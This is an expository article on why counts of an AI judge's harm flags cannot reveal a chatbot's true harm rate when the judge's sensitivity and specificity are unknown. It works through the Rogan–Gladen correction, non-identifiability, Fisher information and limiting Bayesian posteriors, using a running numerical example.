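# Why an AI judge's verdict counts cannot reveal the true harm rate when its error rates are unknown

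## What an AI judge's flag rate measures

An AI judge is a language model or classifier that reads the output of an AI system and labels it harmful or not harmful. Developers use such judges because a popular chatbot produces far more text than people can read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, for instance, lists classifiers and reasoning models among the tools the company uses to look for potentially harmful activity at scale. Researchers also use AI judges. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran a language-model judge over 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to find the ones that touched on suicide or self-harm.

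The simplest result to report from such an exercise is the judge's flag rate, the share of outputs it flags as harmful. This rate can differ from the true harm rate because the judge misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. The size of the difference depends on how often the judge makes each mistake, which is often unknown. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Noisy but Valid* that current practice nonetheless mostly treats the judge's labels as ground truth, and so takes the flag rate as the harm rate.

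Suppose a developer draws 1,000,000 conversations at random from its chatbot's traffic and runs a judge on each one. The judge flags 100,000 as harmful. The flag rate, q, is the probability that the judge labels a conversation harmful, and the developer estimates it to be 0.10. The standard error of that estimate, meaning the typical distance between a sample share and the probability behind it, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000,000) = 0.0003. A 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.0994 to 0.1006, so for practical purposes the developer knows q. But the developer wants to know the harm prevalence, or harm rate, θ, which is the true share of conversations that are harmful.

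θ has meaning only if there is a standard of harm against which the judge can be wrong. We assume there is one, such as a written policy and a panel of careful reviewers whose label counts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat human evaluation as the truth and suppose that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol. Real reviewers do disagree about harm, sometimes badly, but that is a separate problem from the one described here, which remains even when nobody disputes the definition.

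### Sensitivity, specificity and the Youden index

The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a harmful output. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it does not flag a harmless one. Machine-learning papers often use the terms "true positive rate" for Se and "false positive rate" for 1 − Sp.

Suppose the developer's judge has a known Se of 0.85 and a known Sp of 0.95, and 62,500 of the conversations are truly harmful. The expected counts are then as follows.

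| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53,125 | 46,875 | 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,375 | 890,625 | 900,000 |
| Total | 62,500 | 937,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a column. Sensitivity is 53,125 out of 62,500, or 85%, and specificity is 890,625 out of 937,500, or 95%. The developer has only the judge's verdicts, and so sees only the totals at the right-hand edge. The judge wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in twenty, but almost half of its flags are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by fifteen to one.

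The Youden index, J = Se + Sp − 1, combines the two rates into one number. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 to summarize how well a diagnostic test performs. Since J = Se − (1 − Sp), it equals the judge's flag rate on harmful outputs minus its flag rate on harmless ones, here 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, whatever that rate is.

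Few teams publish a full table of this kind from real traffic, but Stamatis and colleagues do. Clinicians who could not see the judge's verdicts reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000 and confirmed suicide or self-harm content in 6. The judge had flagged 11, including all 6 confirmed cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 6/6 and its specificity 589/594, or 99.2%. Even so, its five false flags nearly doubled the rate, from the 1.0% clinicians confirmed to 1.8%. The study comes largely from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Six cases are also weak evidence of perfect sensitivity, and the study's 95% confidence interval for it extends down to 54.1%.

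### The flag-rate equation

A flag can arise in two ways. The conversation is harmful and the judge catches it, which happens with probability θ·Se. Or the conversation is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake, which happens with probability (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). No conversation can be both harmful and harmless, so the two probabilities add up to the flag rate:

q = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

With the numbers above, 0.0625 × 0.85 + 0.9375 × 0.05 = 0.053125 + 0.046875 = 0.10.

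Epidemiologists have long used this equation for diagnostic tests, calling q the apparent prevalence and θ the true prevalence. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) starts from it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it unchanged to language-model judges, treating the evaluation as a classical measurement-error problem in which the human label is the hidden truth and the judge's label is a noisy measurement of it.

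Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form:

q = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

The flag rate rises in a straight line with the true harm rate. If no conversation were harmful, the example's judge would still flag 5% of them, and each additional percentage point of true harm adds 0.8 of a point to the flag rate. The flag rate can therefore overstate or understate harm. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two rates are equal when the true harm rate is θ = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which for this judge is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The flag rate overstates harm when the true rate is below 25%, because false flags outnumber missed cases, and understates it when the true rate is above 25%. Serious harm is usually rare, so overstatement is more common, but it isn't safe to assume. A judge that never raises a false flag but misses some cases would understate harm at any true harm rate above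 zero.

### Correcting the flag rate when both error rates are known

Solving the equation for θ takes two steps. Subtract 1 − Sp from both sides, which removes the flags the judge would raise if nothing were harmful, and then divide by J:

θ = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) presented it for medical screening, after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. In the running example, the correction gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The developer's best estimate is therefore 62,500 harmful conversations, compared with the 100,000 that the judge flagged.

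If the error rates are known exactly, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of verdicts. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give the variance for this case in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The standard error of the estimate of θ is the standard error of q divided by J, which here is 0.0003/0.80 = 0.000375 and gives a 95% interval for θ from about 6.18% to 6.32%. A weaker judge has a smaller J and so a wider interval, but with a million verdicts it would have to be very weak before the developer noticed.

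The correction can change an estimate substantially. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

The formula is undefined when Se = 1 − Sp, because its denominator, J, is then zero. Such a judge flags the same share of outputs whatever the true harm rate, so its verdicts carry no information about harm. Feng and colleagues exclude these judges from their analysis for this reason. The formula can also give an impossible harm rate, such as about −7% when q = 0.10, Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.85. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result outside the range from zero to one means the chosen error rates could not have produced the observed flag rate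 at any prevalence. In this example, a judge with a specificity of 0.85 would raise about 150,000 flags on a million harmless conversations, but a flag rate of 0.10 means it raised only 100,000.

The correction requires both error rates, and small mistakes in either change the result. If the example's specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected harm rate would fall from 6.25% to 5.06%. If the specificity stayed at 0.95 but the sensitivity were 0.75 instead of 0.85, the corrected rate would rise to 7.14%. The one-point change in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about thirty times the standard error of an estimate from a million verdicts.

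Good values for the two rates are hard to find. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the lack of appropriate information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction. Lewis and Torgerson cite a review of 69 prevalence studies that lacked an error-free reference test. None of the studies estimated true prevalence or indicated how accurate its tests were. Lewis and Torgerson also warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population, so a figure from one setting may be wrong in another. This also applies to AI judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated domains such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A judge's overall sensitivity will therefore depend on which harms the traffic contains.

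A team that checks only its judge's flags by hand cannot tell how much harm the judge missed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for eight chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, which were run over collections of human–AI conversations. Where feasible, the team checked the flagged responses by hand. The paper acknowledges that this check can estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not recall (another name for sensitivity) or prevalence in the population. The check fills in only the top row of the two-by-two table. The developer in the running example could review all 100,000 flagged conversations and find the 53,125 harmful ones, but would still not know that another 9,375 were among the 900,000 the judge did not flag.

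### Likelihood, prior, posterior and credible interval

When the error rates are uncertain, many analysts use Bayesian inference, which describes what is known about each unknown quantity with a probability distribution.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknowns. If the judge flags y of n independently drawn conversations, the likelihood is proportional to q^y (1 − q)^(n − y), where the flag-rate equation gives q in terms of θ, Se and Sp.

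The prior is the distribution that the analyst assigns to the unknowns before using the data. It may be nearly flat, or it may reflect outside evidence, such as earlier tests that found specificities between 0.90 and 0.99 for similar judges. Lewis and Torgerson insist that an informative prior needs a robust justification, because it can strongly influence the results.

The posterior is the distribution after the data are observed. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

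With enough data, the choice of prior normally makes little difference, as the flag rate q shows. Suppose the analyst starts with a flat prior on q, which treats every value between zero and one as equally plausible. After 100 verdicts with 10 flags, the 95% credible interval for q runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.17. After 1,000,000 verdicts with 100,000 flags, it runs from 0.0994 to 0.1006, the same as the confidence interval to four decimal places. A different reasonable prior would have given almost the same interval.

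### Identifiability

Whether the same thing happens for θ depends on a property called identifiability. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces its formal definition to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 to set aside the limits of finite samples and assume that the investigator knows the exact probability distribution of the observations. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is compatible with that distribution, and non-identified if different values can give exactly the same distribution. Each of a judge's verdicts is a yes or a no, so the single number q describes the whole distribution, and Koopmans's investigator would know that q is exactly 0.10.

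Sampling error, by contrast, is the gap between the observed share of flags and q, and it shrinks with more verdicts. When q is 0.10, the standard error is 0.003 after 10,000 verdicts, 0.0003 after a million and 0.00003 after a hundred million.

Non-identification is also different from bias. In the running example, the flag rate overstates the harm rate by 3.75 percentage points, and even a hundred million verdicts would not remove that bias. But a developer who knows that Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95 can correct it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Only one harm rate, 6.25%, is compatible with those error rates and a flag rate of exactly 0.10, so θ is identified.

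If Se and Sp are unknown, the developer has one equation with three unknowns (Se, Sp and the true harm rate). Lewis and Torgerson describe the same problem for a single diagnostic test, where the data provide one piece of information about three parameters. Manski writes that collecting more data cannot resolve identification problems and that only better data may mitigate them. Another million verdicts from the same judge would therefore not solve the developer's problem, but reviewers' labels on a random sample of the conversations, both flagged and unflagged, could help.

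## Why verdict counts alone cannot separate harm from judge error

When the judge's error rates are unknown, many combinations of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity fit the same flag rate equally well. This can be proved for any number of verdicts.

### The likelihood depends only on the flag rate

The number of flags, y, among n independent verdicts follows a binomial distribution:

P(y | θ, Se, Sp) = C(n, y) · q^y · (1 − q)^(n − y), where q = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

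C(n, y), the number of ways to choose y outputs from n, doesn't involve the unknowns. The harm rate, sensitivity and specificity enter the formula only through q. Any two settings of these three unknowns that share the same q therefore give the same probability to every possible count. No count can distinguish them, so θ is non-identified. Keeping the full sequence of verdicts instead of the total doesn't help, because the probability of any sequence with y flags is q^y (1 − q)^(n − y), which also depends on the unknowns only through q.

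*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for antibody tests, and *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* (Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues, 2011) reaches it for malaria tests.

The likelihood for AI judges has the same structure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where a developer has a small set of outputs with both human labels and verdicts, and a much larger set with only verdicts. The log-likelihood has six terms. Four come from the human-labelled outputs and contain θ and the judge's error rates in separate combinations. The other two come from the verdict-only outputs and reduce to y·log(q) + (n − y)·log(1 − q). Without human labels, only those two terms remain.

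### Five explanations of the same 100,000 flags

Each row of the following table gives a flag rate of exactly 0.10. The counts are the expected numbers among the developer's 1,000,000 conversations.

| θ | Se | Sp | Harmful | Correct flags | False flags | Missed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | any value | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.143 | 0.70 | 1 | 142,857 | 100,000 | 0 | 42,857 |
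| 0.0625 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 62,500 | 53,125 | 46,875 | 9,375 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 500,000 | 75,000 | 25,000 | 425,000 |

In the first row, the judge is perfect, so the flag rate equals the harm rate. In the second row, the chatbot has produced nothing harmful, so every flag is a mistake. In the last row, there are 500,000 harmful conversations, and the judge misses most of them. The developer sees 100,000 flags and 900,000 unflagged conversations in all five cases, so the verdicts do not even show whether any flags are correct.

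A developer might doubt that its judge misses 85% of harmful conversations, as in the last row, but it would need evidence other than the verdicts, such as earlier tests of the judge. Lower limits on sensitivity and specificity would exclude some rows.

In *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, Gustafson (2005) calls a model non-identified if the prior gives a probability above zero to the set of parameter settings that share their data distribution with at least one other setting. He treats a model as identified for practical purposes if this set contains only a few exceptional settings to which a continuous prior gives no probability. With a single judge of unknown accuracy, every setting produces the same distribution of verdicts as some other setting, so the set is the entire parameter space and the model is non-identified.

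### The surface of equal likelihood

The three unknowns, harm rate, sensitivity and specificity, each lie between zero and one, so every combination of them is a point in a cube. The points that give a flag rate of 0.10 form a curved surface in the cube.

Its shape is easiest to see by cutting the cube at a fixed harm rate. Each cut is a square with Se along one side and Sp along the other, and for any θ below one the surface crosses it in a straight line:

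Sp = 0.90 + [θ/(1 − θ)] · (Se − 0.10)

Every such line passes through the point Se = 0.10, Sp = 0.90, where the judge flags 10% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. The line is horizontal at θ = 0 and steepens as the harm rate rises, with a slope of 1/15 at θ = 0.0625 and 1 at θ = 0.50, until it is vertical at θ = 1. The surface therefore twists through a quarter turn between the θ = 0 face of the cube and the θ = 1 face.

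Even a developer who knew the harm rate could not work out the judge's error rates from the verdict counts. At θ = 0.0625, a judge with Se = 0 and Sp = 0.893 gives the same flag rate as one with Se = 1 and Sp = 0.96, as does every judge on the line between them.

The likelihood is the same everywhere on the surface and falls on both sides of it. With 100,000 flags in 1,000,000 verdicts, changing q from 0.100 to 0.101 makes the data about 250 times less probable. With 1,000 flags in 10,000 verdicts, the same change makes the data only about 5% less probable. More verdicts therefore confine the plausible settings to a thinner layer around the surface, but they do not help distinguish between points on it.

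Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Here every point on the surface is a solution, because q equals the observed share of flags at each one. A program that improves a starting guess step by step will still report a single, precise-looking answer, because it stops when it can no longer raise the likelihood. But a different starting guess can lead it to another point on the surface, with a different harm rate and an equally good fit, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

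### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood falls from its peak, and so how precisely the data can determine a parameter. For the flag rate, it is n/[q(1 − q)], or about 11.1 million in the running example. The standard error of the estimated flag rate is one divided by the square root of this number, or 0.0003.

With three unknowns, Fisher information becomes a three-by-three matrix. To calculate it, we first need to know how quickly the flag rate changes with each unknown:

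- ∂q/∂θ = Se + Sp − 1 = J
- ∂q/∂Se = θ
- ∂q/∂Sp = −(1 − θ)

These three slopes form the gradient, g = (J, θ, −(1 − θ)). The information matrix is

I = n/[q(1 − q)] · g gᵀ

where g gᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in g. For the judge with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95 and a harm rate of 0.0625, the gradient is (0.80, 0.0625, −0.9375) and the products are as follows.

| | θ | Se | Sp |
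|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.6400 | 0.0500 | −0.7500 |
| Se | 0.0500 | 0.0039 | −0.0586 |
| Sp | −0.7500 | −0.0586 | 0.8789 |

The second row is 0.078 times the first, and the third row is −1.17 times the first, so the matrix has only one independent row and its rank is one. The rank is also one at every other setting with a flag rate between zero and one, because all the rows are multiples of g, and g is never zero (θ and 1 − θ cannot both be zero). The number of verdicts appears only in the multiplier in front of the matrix, so a hundred times as many verdicts would make every entry a hundred times larger and leave the rank at one.

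A model is *parameter redundant* if its predictions depend on fewer quantities than it has parameters. *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (2019) explains that the rank of the matrix of slopes equals the number of parameters, or combinations of parameters, that the data can determine. For a single judge, the rank is one, so the data can determine only the combination q.

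The matrix also implies that the verdicts could not single out the right answer even if the developer already knew roughly where it was. Little, Heidenreich and Li (2010), in *Parameter Identifiability and Redundancy*, restate a 1971 theorem by Thomas Rothenberg. Where the rank of the information matrix is constant, and under some technical conditions, the data can distinguish a setting from its close neighbours only if the matrix has full rank, which here would be three. Because the rank is one, every setting has others arbitrarily close to it that fit exactly as well. In the running example, changing the specificity from 0.95 to 0.96 and the harm rate from 6.25% to 7.41% leaves the flag rate at 0.10.

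When both error rates are known, the information about θ is the top-left entry of the matrix, 0.64 × 11.1 million, or about 7.1 million. This corresponds to the standard error of 0.000375 for the corrected harm rate. When the error rates are unknown, a small change in specificity can cancel the effect of a small change in the harm rate on q, so the information about θ falls to zero.

### The label swap

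One pair of matching settings deserves separate attention because a mild assumption removes it. Replace (θ, Se, Sp) with (1 − θ, 1 − Sp, 1 − Se). The flag rate becomes

(1 − θ)(1 − Sp) + θ·Se

which is the original flag rate with its two terms in the opposite order. The running example, (0.0625, 0.85, 0.95), becomes (0.9375, 0.05, 0.15), and q is still 0.10.

The swap exchanges the labels "harmful" and "harmless" between two groups of conversations. In the running example, the judge flags 85% of a small group of 62,500 conversations and 5% of a large group of 937,500. The small group is usually taken to be the harmful one. After the swap, the large group is harmful and the judge flags harmless conversations far more often than harmful ones, so its Youden index is −0.80 instead of 0.80.

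Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, calls this a mirror solution, in which a positive test would indicate that the patient does not have the disease. His formula replaces Se with 1 − Se and Sp with 1 − Sp but does not exchange the two, so it does not preserve the flag rate. In the running example it would give 0.9375 × 0.15 + 0.0625 × 0.95 = 0.20. Gustafson's version, which does exchange them, is correct.

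Gustafson removes the swap by requiring Se + Sp > 1, which means the test is better than chance. He calls this restriction very mild, since researchers can usually rule out a worse-than-chance test before they see any data. The same is true of most AI judges, because anyone who read a few verdicts would probably notice if a judge flagged harmless outputs more often than harmful ones.

### A better-than-chance judge still allows every harm rate

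Requiring J > 0 removes half of the surface but does not narrow the range of possible harm rates. For any harm rate θ between zero and one, consider a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same observed rate q. Raising its sensitivity by a small amount ε adds θ·ε to the flag rate, and lowering its false positive rate by ε·θ/(1 − θ) subtracts the same amount. The flag rate stays at q, but the Youden index rises from zero to ε/(1 − θ), so the judge is now better than chance.

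For instance, a harm rate of 90% is compatible with a flag rate of 0.10 if the judge has Se = 0.11 and Sp = 0.99, because 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.10. This judge is better than chance, with J = 0.10. A harm rate of 0.1% is also compatible with that flag rate if the judge has Se = 0.90 and Sp of about 0.901. Its Youden index is about 0.80, as high as that of the judge in the running example, so even a fairly good Youden index doesn't imply that the harm rate is near the flag rate. Harm rates of 0% and 100% are possible too. If no outputs are harmful, a judge with Sp = 0.90 gives the observed flag rate, and its sensitivity could be as high as 1.

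Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general version of this result for language models that label text. If a model's answers could have the same distribution for positive and negative items, every prevalence from zero to one fits the data. Assuming that positive items attract more positive answers does not narrow this range, because each formalization they consider still allows the two distributions to be equal. For a single yes-or-no verdict, all these formalizations amount to Se + Sp ≥ 1. The result also covers the number of positive answers one model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. They do not claim that the result is mathematically new, and they value it mainly for the discipline it imposes on applied work.

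If we assume the judge is better than chance, the flag rate limits its possible error rates. The flag rate is a weighted average of the judge's flag rate on harmful outputs, Se, and its flag rate on harmless ones, 1 − Sp, so it must lie between the two. Se is the larger for a better-than-chance judge, so a flag rate of 0.10 implies that Se is at least 0.10 and Sp is at least 0.90. A developer who sees few flags from such a judge can infer that it rarely flags harmless outputs, but not that harm is rare, because the judge might also rarely flag harmful ones.

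### A judge at chance and a judge that flags nothing

When a judge performs at chance (J = 0), the first entry of the gradient is zero, so the verdict counts contain no information about θ. Learning both error rates would solve the developer's problem in the running example, but it cannot help with such a judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues therefore assume J ≠ 0 when they derive the large-sample behaviour of the Rogan–Gladen estimate for AI judges.

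If its error rates are known, a judge slightly above chance can still give a precise estimate of the harm rate, but only with a very large sample. At a given flag rate, the information about θ is proportional to J², so a judge with J = 0.01 needs 6,400 times as many verdicts as one with J = 0.80 to estimate the harm rate equally precisely.

The other special case is a flag rate q of exactly zero. Both terms of the flag-rate equation must then be zero, because neither can be negative. One explanation is that there is no harm and the judge never raises a false flag. Another is that the judge never flags anything, whether or not an answer is harmful, so any harm rate is possible. A software fault that records every unreadable answer as "not harmful" could have this effect.

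If the judge's sensitivity is above zero, which is a weak assumption, then q = 0 implies both θ = 0 and Sp = 1, so the single equation determines two unknowns. But the developer never observes q directly. After 1,000,000 verdicts with no flags, the 95% upper confidence limit for q is about three in a million. True flags cannot exceed total flags, so θ·Se is at most q, and θ is at most q/Se. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.50, this puts the upper limit on the harm rate at about six in a million. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.00001, the limit is about 30%. A judge with that lower sensitivity and no false flags would have roughly a 37% chance of flagging none of the conversations even if 100,000 of them were harmful.

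### Why a very large sample doesn't help

A million observations measure the flag rate very precisely but do not reveal the harm rate. If the flag rate changed, the developer could infer that the harm rate, the judge's error rates or some combination of them had changed. However, the five settings in the table predict exactly the same flag rate, so measuring it more precisely cannot help the developer choose between them.

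Kadane counts each patient's true disease status as an unknown, along with the test's sensitivity and specificity. With one test per patient, there are n results and n + 2 unknowns for n patients. Similarly, the developer has 1,000,000 verdicts and 1,000,002 unknowns. Each additional conversation adds one verdict, but also one more unobserved true label.

Dividing the sample into random groups doesn't help either, because each group has the same expected flag rate and repeats the same equation. Gustafson makes this point about a design that applies two tests to two subpopulations. The design can identify prevalence when prevalence differs between the subpopulations, but if researchers form the groups by tossing coins, the information matrix no longer has full rank and the model is not identifiable.

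A more sophisticated statistical method cannot avoid the problem, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove for confidence intervals. Suppose a procedure produces intervals that contain the true harm rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. For a given flag rate, the verdicts have the same distribution whether the true harm rate is 0%, 100% or anything in between. The interval must therefore include 0% at least 95% of the time, because that might be the true rate, and the same holds for 100%. It can miss each of them at most 5% of the time, so at least 90% of the time it includes both and covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

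This argument holds for any sample size. Even with a million verdicts, a 95% interval that is usually narrower than the whole range must either contain the true harm rate less than 95% of the time for some harm rates or rely on outside information about the judge. The theorem as stated allows judges that are no better than chance, but the argument also works if we assume the judge is better than chance. As the construction above shows, for every harm rate there is a better-than-chance judge that would produce the same flag rate.

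Epidemiologists have encountered this limit when planning surveys. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, describe plans for a survey of *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm, in a refugee population. The available tests, serology and microscopy, were both imperfect. An earlier study gave a 95% credible interval for prevalence from 0.52 to 0.91, and the planners wanted a new survey to narrow that interval to a width of 0.1. They had useful prior information about both tests, unlike a developer who knows nothing about its judge. Even so, an infinite sample would have narrowed the interval only to a width of about 0.3.

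## Where the posterior settles as verdicts grow without limit

An analyst can calculate a posterior for the harm rate θ even though θ is non-identified, because Bayes' rule needs only a likelihood and a prior whose total probability is one. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, points out that non-identification causes no conceptual difficulty in this calculation. As data accumulate, however, the posterior for an identified quantity shrinks towards a single point, while the posterior for θ approaches a distribution that still has some width, called the limiting posterior.

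Suppose the developer gives the harm rate a flat prior between zero and one. Tests of similar judges have convinced it that sensitivity is at least 0.70 and specificity at least 0.85, but it considers all values above those limits equally plausible. It treats the three unknowns as independent. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, analyzes this prior, with the same limits, for a trait that a test sometimes misclassifies.

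### Rewriting the unknowns

The likelihood depends on θ, Se and Sp only through the flag rate q, so it helps to replace (θ, Se, Sp) with (q, Se, Sp). For example, (0.0625, 0.85, 0.95) becomes (0.10, 0.85, 0.95). This loses no information, because the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers θ from q, Se and Sp whenever the judge is better than chance. Under the developer's prior, the judge is always better than chance, because the lower limits on Se and Sp add up to more than one.

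Gustafson calls this kind of rewriting a transparent reparameterization. It separates the unknowns that fully determine the distribution of the data, here q, from those that do not appear in the likelihood, here Se and Sp. *Issues of parameterization and computation for posterior inference in partially identified models* (2024) lists two conditions. Given q, the data must not depend on Se or Sp. Ordinary large-sample theory must also apply to the model for the data given q, so that the estimate of q converges to the true value at the usual rate. The judge's verdicts meet both conditions because the number of flags is binomial with probability q.

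The set (q, θ, Sp) is as transparent as (q, Se, Sp), and the density derived below uses it. The method also extends to more than one flag rate. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) applies it to two groups whose outcomes come from the same imperfect measurement, where the data determine one apparent rate for each group. A developer who ran one judge on two versions of a chatbot would have this structure, and the likelihood would contain the two flag rates but not Se or Sp.

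### The prior conditioned on the true flag rate

In the new unknowns, the posterior after y flags in n verdicts is

p(q, Se, Sp | y) ∝ [q^y (1 − q)^(n − y) · π(q)] · π(Se, Sp | q)

Here π(q) is the prior for the flag rate implied by the priors on θ, Se and Sp, and π(Se, Sp | q) is the prior for the error rates given that the flag rate is q. The verdicts appear only inside the square brackets, which give the posterior for q, so the last factor stays the same however many verdicts are collected.

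As n grows, the posterior for q concentrates on the true flag rate, which is 0.10 in the running example. The posterior for the error rates approaches π(Se, Sp | q = 0.10). Since the harm rate θ is a function of q, Se and Sp, its posterior approaches π(θ | q = 0.10), which is its prior conditioned on the true flag rate.

If we draw a billion settings of (θ, Se, Sp) from the developer's prior, calculate the flag rate of each and keep only the settings whose flag rate is very close to 0.10, the harm rates of those settings follow the limiting posterior. The verdicts determine which settings we keep, but only the prior determines how many of them have a harm rate of 2% and how many have one of 9%.

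The same structure appears in other problems. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) considers a table of four observed counts with an eight-parameter model, and shows that the data never update the prior for the non-identified parameters given the identified ones. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, traces the general result to a 1998 paper by Poirier and credits Moon and Schorfheide with a rigorous proof in 2012. They proved convergence in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and its limit give to any event shrinks to zero. Jiang extends the result to methods that replace the likelihood with conditions on averages.

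The verdicts can still change the developer's beliefs about the error rates. The prior allowed any specificity from 0.85 to 1. A better-than-chance judge with a flag rate of 0.10 must have a specificity of at least 0.90, so the limiting posterior rules out values below 0.90. Gustafson calls this "indirect learning" because the verdicts change these beliefs only through the flag rate, q.

### The identification region

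The limiting posterior covers the identification region, the set of harm rates compatible with the exact flag rate and the assumed restrictions on Se and Sp, as Gustafson (2010), in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*, explains. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, with a + b greater than one, the region runs

from 1 − (1 − q)/b* to q/a*, where a* = max(a, q) and b* = max(b, 1 − q)

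The starred limits combine the developer's assumptions with the constraints Se ≥ q and Sp ≥ 1 − q, which hold for any better-than-chance judge with flag rate q.

The two ends of the region follow from the Rogan–Gladen formula, θ = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1). At a fixed flag rate q, the harm rate θ rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity. It is therefore highest, at q/a*, when specificity is perfect (Sp = 1) and sensitivity is the lowest permitted (Se = a*). Every flag is then correct, and the judge misses as much harm as is permitted. The harm rate is lowest, at (q + b* − 1)/b* = 1 − (1 − q)/b*, when sensitivity is perfect (Se = 1) and specificity is the lowest permitted (Sp = b*). The judge then misses no harm and raises as many false flags as are permitted.

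In the running example, a = 0.70, b = 0.85 and q = 0.10, so a* = 0.70 and b* = 0.90. The region runs from 1 − 0.90/0.90 = 0 to 0.10/0.70 = 0.143, so anywhere from zero to about 143,000 of the million conversations could be harmful.

If the developer assumed only that the judge is better than chance, a* would be 0.10 and b* would be 0.90. The region would then run from 0 to 1, matching the earlier result that a better-than-chance judge is consistent with every harm rate. The lower limit of 0.70 on sensitivity reduces the upper end to 0.143.

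Restrictions can also conflict with the data. Suppose the developer had assumed that any better-than-chance judge of this type wrongly flags at least 2% of harmless outputs, and then observed a flag rate of 1%. No harm rate would fit both, so the identification region would be empty. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) checks for such conflicts by placing a posterior on the identified set itself. A high posterior probability that the set is empty is strong evidence against the restrictions. Lower limits on Se and Sp alone, like those in the running example, never make the set empty, because every flag rate is consistent with at least one harm rate.

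### The density within the region

The developer's prior also determines how the limiting posterior distributes its probability within the region. We can derive the density by replacing Se with q and keeping θ and Sp.

When θ and Sp are fixed, the flag rate q changes by θ for each unit change in Se, so an interval of flag rates of width dq corresponds to an interval of sensitivities of width dq/θ. The developer's prior is uniform over the permitted values of (θ, Se, Sp), so its density in terms of (θ, q, Sp) is proportional to 1/θ.

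To find the density of θ at a given flag rate, integrate over specificity. The factor 1/θ doesn't depend on specificity, so the integral is 1/θ multiplied by the length of the permitted range of Sp. This is also the length of the permitted range of the false positive rate, f = 1 − Sp. At a given θ and q, the flag-rate equation gives

Se = [q − (1 − θ)f]/θ

Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so f must be at least (q − θ)/(1 − θ). Sensitivity must be at least a*, so f can be at most (q − a*θ)/(1 − θ). The false positive rate must also lie between 0 and 1 − b*. Subtracting the larger of the two lower limits from the smaller of the two upper limits gives the formula in Gustafson's 2011 paper:

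π(θ | q) ∝ (1/θ) · [min{(q − a*θ)/(1 − θ), 1 − b*} − max{(q − θ)/(1 − θ), 0}]

The constant of proportionality makes the total probability equal to one. Each harm rate corresponds to a straight line in the square of sensitivities and specificities, and the quantity in square brackets measures how much of that line falls within the developer's limits.

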